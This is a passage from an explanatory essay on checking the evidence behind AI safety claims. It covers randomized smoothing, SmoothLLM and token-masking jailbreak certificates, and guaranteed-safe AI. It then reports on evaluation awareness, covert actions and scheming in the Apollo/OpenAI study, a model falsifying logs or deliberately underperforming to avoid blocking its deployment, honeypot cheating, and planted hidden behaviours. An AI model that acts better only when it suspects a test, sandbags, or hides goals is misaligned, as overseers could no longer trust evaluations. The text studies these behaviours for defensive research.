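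The new rule makes the results reproducible, but the reference software also rounds, so a borderline case could come out differently elsewhere. A developer can avoid most of these discrepancies by proving a margin larger than any plausible rounding error, such as $h \ge 0.001$ instead of $h > 0$. The developers of PyRAT, a verification tool, say its bounds also account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A compressed copy with rounded weights still needs its own proof.

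### Randomized smoothing

A developer can wrap a large network in a system that is easier to prove things about than the network itself. *Randomized smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard guarantee for image classifiers in 2019.

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each brightness value, and suppose the winning label has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half. Then the vote returns the same label for every image within a distance of

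$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A normal variable has probability $p$ of being less than $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above its mean. For $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.326, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is about 1.16.

The formula describes a network with a flat boundary between two labels. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations away, a distance of 1.16. An attacker who moves the image that far puts half the copies on each side and ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues showed that no other arrangement of labels lets the attacker win with a smaller change.

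Testing an ordinary network with random changes to its input reveals little about the worst change. Random changes can support a worst-case claim here because the smoothed system classifies an image by averaging over noisy copies of it. The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so much that a 99% majority for one image can't vanish for the other.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so testers estimate it by sampling. If 299 noisy copies all get the same label, the zero-failure bound gives $p \ge 0.99$ with 95% confidence.

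| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified radius with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 95% | 0.82 |
| 299 | 99% | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 1.72 |
| 3,000,000 | 99.9999% | 2.38 |

The guarantee is probabilistic because $p$ is estimated from a sample, and an unlucky sample could make the estimate too high and the certificate false. Someone who certifies 1,000 images at 95% confidence might issue up to about 50 false certificates. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the same radius takes 688 copies instead of 299.

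The certificate covers only the smoothed system. The underlying network could label nearly all the noisy copies correctly and still get the original image wrong. Each vote may require hundreds of runs, so a developer might certify the vote and then run the network only once per image to save time, but the guarantee would not cover those single runs.

The radius is also smaller than it may sound. A change of length 1.16, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour image, moves each value by only about 0.021, or five steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Shifting the whole image sideways by a few pixels is often a much larger change.

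### Certificates for prompts

Researchers need another kind of noise for text. *SmoothLLM*, a defence that Robey helped to develop, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful and returns a reply that agrees with the majority.

SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the results. This works against attacks such as GCG, which adds a string of odd characters to a harmful request, because changing a few of those characters often breaks the attack. SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that the attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the string have changed. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 at random. There is an 86% chance that at least eight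 of the changes hit the string. If eight are always enough to break the attack ($k = 8$), a vote among ten copies fails less than once in 1,000 times.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found that attacks became less successful gradually as more characters changed, with no point at which they all stopped working. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the success rate after $k$ changes as

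$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013,$$

which levels off at 1.3%. Their revised guarantee therefore lets an attack survive $k$ or more changes with a probability of up to $\varepsilon$. On this curve, six changes are enough for $\varepsilon = 5\%$. With the same prompt lengths as before, each copy is then safe with a probability of at least 93%, and a vote among ten copies fails about once in 50,000 times.

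That last step needs $\varepsilon$ to hold for each attack string separately, but the curve shows an average over many strings. If 5% of strings survive any number of changes and the rest always fail, the average is still 5%. The vote never stops those 5%, so the defence fails against one attack in 20.

The guarantee follows from $\varepsilon$, which is only a test result. The curve also comes from attackers who weren't trying to beat this defence, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that an attacker can't adapt to the random changes during a vote. Someone who knows about SmoothLLM could look for strings that survive most changes, much as Athalye and colleagues defeated random resizing by averaging over it. Many attacks don't rely on a fragile string at all. A request in the past tense, for example, is still readable with a few wrong letters. Robey's jailbreaking method, PAIR, produces ordinary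 sentences, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that more characters must change before it fails.

### A certificate with an error in its theorem

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to avoid assuming anything about how attacks behave. Their system hides a random selection of the user's tokens (words or word fragments) from the model, repeats this many times and takes a vote on whether to refuse. They also train the model to cope with the missing tokens.

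Suppose the prompt has $N$ tokens, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker has changed $r$. The chance that a copy contains none of the changed tokens is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

On those copies, the model's input is the same as it would be without the attack, so the attacker can influence at most a share $1 - \rho$ of the votes.

The argument is correct up to this point, but the theorem then treats the decision as safe if the winning side leads by more than $1 - 2\rho$. The lead has to exceed $2 - 2\rho$, because an attacker who controls a share $1-\rho$ of the votes can move them from one side to the other. The proof printed below the theorem also gives $2 - 2\rho$.

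The difference matters even in a simple case. Suppose each copy keeps 70% of the tokens and the model refuses every copy of a harmful request. An attacker replaces one token with a trigger that makes the model comply. The trigger appears in 70% of the copies, so the majority vote changes from refusal to compliance. The theorem as stated would have certified this prompt against a one-token change.

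The second column below gives the most changes the corrected formula could certify, even for a model that refuses every copy of the original prompt. The other figures are from the paper. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Tokens kept | Most changes the corrected formula allows | Median number reported as certified | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 28 | 34.2% |
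| 20% | 3 | 24 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 1 | 21 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 0 | 15 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 0 | 8 | 67.9% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend keeping 70%, where the corrected certificate covers no changes. They also report an average certified radius of about 15 tokens for that setting, but even the mistaken formula allows at most seven changes with their 100,000 samples. Settings that do give a certificate make the model much worse at answering ordinary questions.

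The attack tests don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The result is promising, but the defence still needs testing against an adaptive attack.

Even with the right formula, the certificate would measure change by the number of words replaced, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" and "How do I move into my neighbour's house?" differ by one word, so a system certified to make the same decision after any one-word change has to refuse both or answer both. A French translation keeps the meaning but changes nearly every word, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The proof also compares only prompts of equal length, so it doesn't cover an attack string added at the end.

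### Drawing boxes around rewordings

The competition's safeNLP problems, which involve classifying sentences, are designed to follow meaning more closely. They use a small classifier that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another handles medical questions.

The safeNLP benchmark used rewordings of each sentence with altered characters, altered words or entirely new phrasing. A language model turned each rewording into a list of 30 numbers, called an *embedding*. Sentences with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The verifier had to show that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing all the embeddings for a given sentence.

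The two best tools settled all 1,080 boxes, proving 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. A proof covers every point in its box, but the points are lists of numbers, not sentences, and a new rewording of a sentence may land outside the box. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces, so 662 refuted boxes don't mean that 662 sentences have a rewording the classifier gets wrong.

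A rough calculation shows how easily a new rewording could fall outside. Suppose a box comes from $n$ rewordings and somebody generates another one in the same way. For any one of the 30 numbers, the new value is equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$, so it is the highest or lowest with probability $2/(n+1)$. If the 30 numbers varied independently, the new rewording would be inside the box with probability

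$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{n+1}\right)^{30}.$$

The chance that the box contains a new rewording is 5% when it is drawn around 20 rewordings and 55% when it is drawn around 100. Reaching 95% would take nearly 1,200. The exact figures will differ for real embeddings, whose dimensions probably don't vary independently, but a box drawn around a few dozen examples may miss most of the sentences it is meant to cover. A user's own rewordings could differ from the generated ones even more. The verification inside the box is exact, but the assumption that the box covers the relevant sentences still rests on sampling.

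### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

All of these proofs concern what a network outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world. This requires a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

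The case for proof rests partly on the limits of testing. If one failure of a very capable system could be catastrophic, it is too dangerous to wait to learn about it from experience, and a system that outwits its testers may pass every test. Nobody has to trust the system or person that found a proof, because a much simpler program can check each step. Advanced AI could therefore do most of the modeling and proof writing, while people concentrated on the specification.

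The competition offers some evidence that AI can help. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and its developers built it in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they don't yet require tools to output proofs that another program can check, a requirement that Ladner and colleagues describe as a longer-term goal.

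Critics doubt that anyone can write the specification or the model for the dangers that matter most. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through a model, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough. Proving that a new molecule won't hurt anybody, for instance, would require a reliable mathematical account of the human body. Even "don't help burglars" has no precise definition, since the same explanation of a lock may help a thief or a locksmith.

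Supporters answer that the model doesn't have to predict everything. It can cover a wide range of possibilities, and the system can switch to a safe fallback if events don't match the model. This is reasonable, but covering more possibilities can make safety harder to prove. In the two-input network, the widest bounds were valid but too loose to prove that a safe system was safe. Similarly, a model broad enough to cover everything people might do with an AI's advice could make it impossible to prove almost any advice safe.

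The evidence so far favours supporters of proof on narrow tasks and critics on open-ended ones. Proof works for collision avoidance because five numbers describe the situation and engineers could write down what the network should do. Faster verifiers will extend proofs to larger networks, but they won't provide a definition of harm or a complete list of rewordings.

A developer can still prove something useful about a system built around a model that nobody fully understands. For example, a proof that the surrounding software never lets an agent send money without a person's approval would hold whatever text the agent reads, and it wouldn't need a theory of how the agent thinks. The proof would have to assume that the approval step can't be bypassed, and it wouldn't rule out the agent persuading the person to approve a bad payment.

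## Systems that can recognise a test

A proof about the approval step holds whether or not anyone is testing the agent, but a test result carries over to use only if the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. This premise of sameness is usually safe for a fixed machine. A pressure valve in good repair opens at the same pressure in a laboratory and in a factory, because nothing in it responds to the change of place.

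A language model's behaviour depends on everything in its input, and tests often contain clues that they are tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. If that recognition changes what the model does, tests it recognises measure only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested. The failure rates in this table are invented.

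| Model | Failure rate when it takes the situation for a test | Failure rate when it takes the situation for real use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1% | 5% |

A tester who runs 3,000 scenarios that both models recognise as tests should expect about three failures from each model, or about 30 from each with 30,000 scenarios. The extra runs make the estimate of 0.1% more precise, but they don't help the tester distinguish A from B. In a million uses that the models treat as real, A would fail about 1,000 times and B about 50,000 times.

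A model may recognise only some tests, and it may sometimes mistake real use for a test. Let $a$ be the share of tests that it takes for tests and $b$ the share of real uses that it takes for tests. Let $t$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $u$ its failure rate when it doesn't. The failure rate is then $at + (1-a)u$ in testing and $bt + (1-b)u$ in use, so testing understates it by

$$(a-b)(u-t).$$

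If model B recognises 80% of tests and suspects a test in 5% of real uses, it fails 1.08% of the time in testing and 4.76% of the time in use. The tester would notice a problem but would underestimate the failure rate in use by a factor of more than four.

The difference disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings ($a = b$) or if its suspicion has no effect on failures ($u = t$). More realistic tests bring $a$ closer to $b$. Researchers can estimate $u - t$ by altering the model's internal representation of being in a test. The formula assumes that tests and real uses are otherwise alike, which makes real experiments harder to interpret.

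### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, first saw such remarks appear unprompted in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this count is only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 doesn't always verbalise this awareness.

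A tester can also ask the model directly whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted remarks from prompted awareness, the ability to tell test data from deployment data when asked. Prompted awareness can overstate the problem, because a model that answers correctly might never have considered the question on its own.

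Another method uses a *linear probe*, which scores a prompt by computing a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes that separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance). But the probes may have picked up a difference in format, and even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the model, not that it affects the model's decisions.

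### The anti-scheming study

Evaluation awareness may explain part of an impressive result in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. *Scheming* means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another goal. As a proxy for it, the researchers counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about general rules against scheming before acting.

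According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate of covert actions across a varied set of tests fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests.

They had at least become more likely to mention them. Hobbhahn says that some of the training at least doubled evaluation awareness, even though the researchers had removed from the training data every transcript that showed it.

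To find out whether the model's awareness of being tested affected the results, the researchers edited its reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they deleted passages that mentioned a test, and less common when they inserted such passages from another transcript into reasoning that didn't mention one.

This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be. A model could mention tests more often in the scenarios where it behaves well because artificial-looking scenarios are also less tempting. Editing the reasoning avoids this problem by keeping the scenario the same. But it can't show whether the belief or the wording changed the behaviour, since an inserted remark about a test might make the model more careful just as any reminder would. The deletions may also understate the effect because, as Hobbhahn acknowledges, removing the visible remarks may leave the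 underlying recognition in place.

The edits don't establish how much of the thirtyfold fall comes from awareness, but a rough calculation helps. Suppose the training changed nothing in scenarios that o3 takes for real, and that o3 behaves no worse when it suspects a test. It would then still act covertly in at least 13% of the scenarios it takes for real. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, it would have to recognise at least

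$$1 - \frac{0.4}{13} \approx 97\%$$

of the scenarios, assuming they are all about equally tempting. If awareness exactly doubled, it would have had to start at nearly half. We can't rule this out, because nobody knows how often the models recognise a test without mentioning it. It seems more likely that the training reduced covert actions in both conditions and that awareness made the reduction look larger than it was.

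### Awareness that rose before safety training

The same study also found that during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which a model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This model hadn't yet received any safety training, so the rise can't help explain the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4%.

Hobbhahn described the run as coming from a bigger model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a later and more detailed account on OpenAI's research blog, that it was part of o3's own training. That training didn't include alignment tests. The model's stated awareness of alignment testing stayed at zero on capability tests, so it hadn't simply started to call everything an alignment test.

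Schoen and Nitishinskaya also counted *metagaming*, meaning any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight from outside the scenario's story. They compared the model at the end of this run with the released o3, which had received further training.

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
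| A high score would block the model's deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the first scenario learned to be honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In the second scenario, the misaligned action was to underperform on purpose, and it became more common as metagaming did. The further training changed many things at once, so neither result shows that metagaming caused the change in behaviour. But the second result is a reason not to assume that a model always behaves better when it thinks about being tested.

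### More and less realistic tests

One way to check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is to make the test more obvious. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a *honeypot*, a scenario built to tempt a model into misbehaving, by adding a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

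If Fable 5.2 believed the line every time, $t$ is about 7% in this scenario. The original 34% may already include runs in which the model suspected a test, so $u$ is at least 34%. A low cheating rate on a recognisable honeypot would therefore be weak evidence of how this model behaves elsewhere. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws.

However, the line could have worked by signalling to the model that somebody cares how it behaves. If so, a message that a colleague would review the work might have had the same effect. Trying both messages would help separate the two explanations. peralice calls the results tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and from a change chosen because it had looked the most telling in earlier experiments.

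Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a test called "Respecting warnings" with their behaviour in similar real cases from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

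The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. They respected the warning in 61.3% of the attempts in which they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. The lower rate makes sense, because a model that suspects a planted instruction has a reason to ignore a warning. But the guesses were not randomly assigned. A warning that looks like an injection could cause the wrong guess and also lead the model to ignore the warning, whether or not it was thinking about tests.

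The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, so part of the gap may come from harder tasks. OpenAI found that models with better test results still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong failure rates.

Reusing real conversations is a more thorough way to make tests realistic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, then repeated the count on real traffic after the model's release. Evaluation awareness in the simulation was close to the level in real traffic and far below that in traditional tests.

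This design tests the sameness premise directly, because it compares predictions with real use. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in the training reward, which was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 instead of 1.7).

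Williams and colleagues separated two sources of error. To measure the effect of the artificial environment, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations and compared the results with its real traffic. To measure the effect of changing users and topics, they kept the environment and model the same and switched between old and new conversations. These comparisons concern sameness and scope, respectively. The largest errors came mostly from the environment, and without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. But an artificial environment can change a model's behaviour without the model recognising it, for instance if a simulated tool returns different data, so we can't attribute all of this error to awareness.

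Replaying ordinary conversations is also of little use for testing dangers that rarely arise in them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes scenarios that give a model an opportunity to sabotage research, and the institute compares these scenarios with records of its own staff using Claude Code. Some recognition of the test may be unavoidable in such scenarios. If models are not yet given a certain high-stakes task in real use, a model that receives it has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details.

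Realistic details can make a test less convincing to a model that has false beliefs. Hobbhahn recalls that models were sometimes so confused about the date that a correct one made them suspicious. In another test, about a successor to o4-mini, the model wouldn't accept that o4 or o5 existed, and Apollo had to change the scenario. A setting that seemed real to one generation of models may also be obviously artificial to the next, so testers have to check its realism again for each new model.

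### Altering the representation of a test

Changing a scenario to make it more realistic may also make it easier, harder or more tempting. *Activation steering* avoids this by leaving the scenario alone and partly removing a direction from the model's activations, as Angell and colleagues did to weaken refusals. Here the direction $v$ distinguishes tests from real situations, and researchers can find it by comparing the activations for "this is a fictional scenario" and "this is a real scenario". The activations $h$ then become

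$$h' = h - \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If failures become more common, the model's good behaviour depended partly on whatever $v$ represents.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments on honeypots and on longer conversations with an automated auditor. According to Hobbhahn, the researchers identified internal features that had become more active during alignment training and suppressed some of them. Suppressing one for "fake or suspicious content" greatly reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and increased misaligned behaviour. Hua adds in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that steering against awareness only sometimes increased misaligned responses.

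The effects in later models seem to be small so far. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these representations in that model led to "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this awareness had shown only modest effects on behaviour.

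Steering can affect a model's recognition of a test even when the model never puts it into words, whereas editing the model's written reasoning may miss it. But $v$ may represent more than being in a test. If steering also makes the model less alert to suspicious content in general, the model might fail to notice that an email is a scam or that a request is harmful. It would then misbehave more often even if recognising the test had never influenced it.

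One control is to subtract a random direction of the same length, but most random directions probably do little, as with random changes to a model's weights. Suppressing an equally prominent but unrelated concept would be a stronger control. Researchers could also steer the model on real conversations that it already treats as real. Steering has little test awareness to remove there, so if failures rise as much as they do on tests, it is probably doing some other damage.

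It also helps to check that $v$ still separates tests from real use on new data. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) projects each token's activations onto $v$, averages over the prompt and computes the AUROC on a different dataset. It then plots the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which treats 0.2 and 0.8 as equally strong signals. But at 0.2, $v$ usually gives tests lower scores than real situations, so subtracting $v$ could make a real situation look more like a test.

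A small effect from steering is also ambiguous. The model may behave much the same whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have only partly suppressed that recognition. In its 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes a measure that comes closer to capturing how recognising a test affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2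 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of the transcripts. If awareness had prevented misbehaviour in all of the 43%, the rate without it would be as high as 44%. If awareness had caused the misbehaviour, the rate without it could be zero. Suppressing awareness in the same scenarios and counting the failures again would narrow that range, provided the steering did no other damage.

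## Criteria for accepting a margin as genuine

A reported margin depends on the premises of detection, coverage, scope and sameness. Testers can check sameness, for example, by comparing simulated conversations with real traffic. They can also check the other three premises, although each check can mislead.

### Planting a failure to test the search

When an attack finds no counterexample, either the network is robust or the attack is too weak. To tell these apart, a tester can run the same attack on a network that certainly has a counterexample. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this with a *binarization test*:

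1. Take a test image and the region of permitted changes around it.
2. Draw random points well inside the region and others on its edge.
3. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
4. Train a new last layer to give the original image and the inner points one label and the edge points another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network.

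Every sampled edge point is now a counterexample, because it lies within the permitted region and gets a different label from the original image. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds a counterexample, and the pass mark is 95%. The test keeps the earlier layers because they may be stopping the attack. For instance, if a defence rounds brightness values, the altered network still rounds them, and an attack that gets stuck on a zero gradient will get stuck again.

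Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed. Nobody had yet broken two of those 11 defences. In the evaluation of the first, the attack found a counterexample for only 4% of the test images, because the code let part of the network change during the attack. After the researchers fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The second defence used a detector to reject manipulated images, but its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack on both the classifier and the detector reduced the accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

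This test supports the coverage premise, since it checks whether the search can reach the worst cases. But two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack looked for images that would change the classifier's answer, so when the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The altered network classified every original image correctly, so the test couldn't expose this mistake. In the other, the altered network was so easy to fool that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

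Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then gives a random search about as many tries as the attack had. If the attack scores 97% and the random search 90%, the attack's passing the test means little, but it means much more if the random search scores 5%.

A test can also be too hard. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences scored below 95% themselves. A low score is a reason to distrust an attack that finds no counterexamples, but any it does find are still valid.

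### Failures that strong attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues planted failures to test verifiers, so they needed failures that ordinary attacks would miss. Their training method combines two penalties.

One penalty applies to a chosen point near the edge of the permitted region. It disappears once the wrong label's score exceeds the right label's by 0.01, which keeps the wrong label's lead small. The other penalty comes from adversarial training across the region. Learning from each new batch of inputs that fooled the network tended to undo what it had learned from earlier batches, so Zhou and colleagues kept the inputs from the latest 300 rounds.

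One penalty pushes the network to make a mistake in a region where the other removes mistakes, which leaves a tiny pocket of failure. In one network with 25 input values, each allowed to change by up to 0.5, the nearest correctly labelled point was on average 0.00026 from the planted failure. If a pocket extended that far in every direction, a random draw from the region would land in it about once in $10^{82}$ tries.

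Zhou and colleagues kept 206 failures, in 25 of their 26 networks, that AutoAttack and projected gradient descent had both missed. The gradient descent ran for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Anyone can confirm that the failures exist by running the networks on the chosen points, so they prove that a strong attack can find no failure where one exists. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, because Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to hide their failures.

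Three leading verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) reported proofs that some of these networks were safe around a planted failure, which a sound verifier can't prove. The first two relied on the same software package, which mishandled layers that average values over small windows because it treated the windows as never overlapping. Its developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown.

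Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug, their agreement would have been weak evidence that a proof was right. A verifier that makes no false claims on these cases isn't necessarily sound either, since one that never finishes a proof would also make none. So the tester should also check how many true claims the verifier can prove.

### Planted failures in language models

With a language model, planted failures are easiest to use for testing the judge. A tester can mix replies that people have already identified as harmful into the judge's workload and count how many it catches. This test supports the detection premise. Measuring the noise floor can't replace this test, because a judge that misses the same harmful reply every time will look perfectly stable.

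Testing a whole investigation requires planting a behaviour in the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. They trained each version on either conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or documents that described it, and used one of two methods to train it not to confess, which made 56 models in all. A second language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about what was hidden.

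With ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. On models trained on documents, it succeeded more than 80% of the time. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared with the more effective training against confession.

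A success rate on one kind of planted failure doesn't carry over to other kinds. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and an investigation never raises a false alarm. If the investigation catches 87% of hidden behaviours, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 10% to 1.4%. If it catches only 35%, the probability falls to 6.7%. A developer who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't tell which figure to use.

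Real investigations are also harder than these experiments. The investigator knew there was something to find, and the researchers could check its ten guesses against the known answer. A developer would have to test every guess.

### How failures respond to larger changes

A tester can check an attack for faults by varying the size of the permitted change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend plotting the attack's success rate against this size. Every counterexample within a small limit is also within a larger one, so the success rate of a working attack shouldn't fall as the limit grows. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so the rate should reach 100%.

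Sometimes a simple argument shows, before any testing, the minimum share of images that must have a counterexample. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every value may change by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The classifier gives that square one label, which is wrong for 90% of the images if there are ten equally common classes, so at least 90% of the images have a counterexample. The success rates in this table are invented.

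| Permitted change per brightness value | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4% | 6% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 100% |

Attack A's success rate falls from 9% to 7% when the perturbation limit doubles, so at the larger limit it missed failures it had already found at the smaller one. At a limit of 0.5, it succeeds on 12% of images, although at least 90% have a counterexample. The tester can conclude that the attack missed counterexamples for at least 78% of the images, without finding any of them.

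Carlini and colleagues suggest related checks. Doubling the number of steps shouldn't noticeably improve the attack, and random guessing shouldn't find failures that a gradient-based search missed. They describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically.

For a language model, the size of a change could be the number of attempts or the amount of retraining. Unlimited retraining has a clear endpoint, since enough training on harmful answers should make a model give them. If a retraining attack fails however long it runs, the training code is probably faulty. Unlimited rewording has no such endpoint, because the tester could replace the harmful request with a harmless one.

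These checks also concern coverage, and an attack can pass them all and still underestimate the failure rate. Attack B's curve looks sensible, but the true rate at 0.02 could be 15% instead of 6%. A flat curve gives no reason to expect safety beyond the largest size tested, as the Borwein integrals and the safety basins of open chat models show.

### Fresh perturbations and advance forecasts

A developer who uses a test to improve a system can no longer treat that test as independent evidence. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness. Testing with a different attack of the same type may not make the estimate much more reliable. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested image classifiers with 32 attacks of five types, including stretching the image and altering its compression. Classifiers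 that resisted one type didn't necessarily resist the others.

A developer should set aside whole kinds of perturbation for testing. If the developer has tuned refusals on French translations, a few unused French sentences make a weak test, and a language that nobody used in tuning makes a better one. Ideally, people outside the development team choose the held-out kinds, keep them secret and run the tests once. If the developer uses the results to fix the model, those kinds no longer count as held out.

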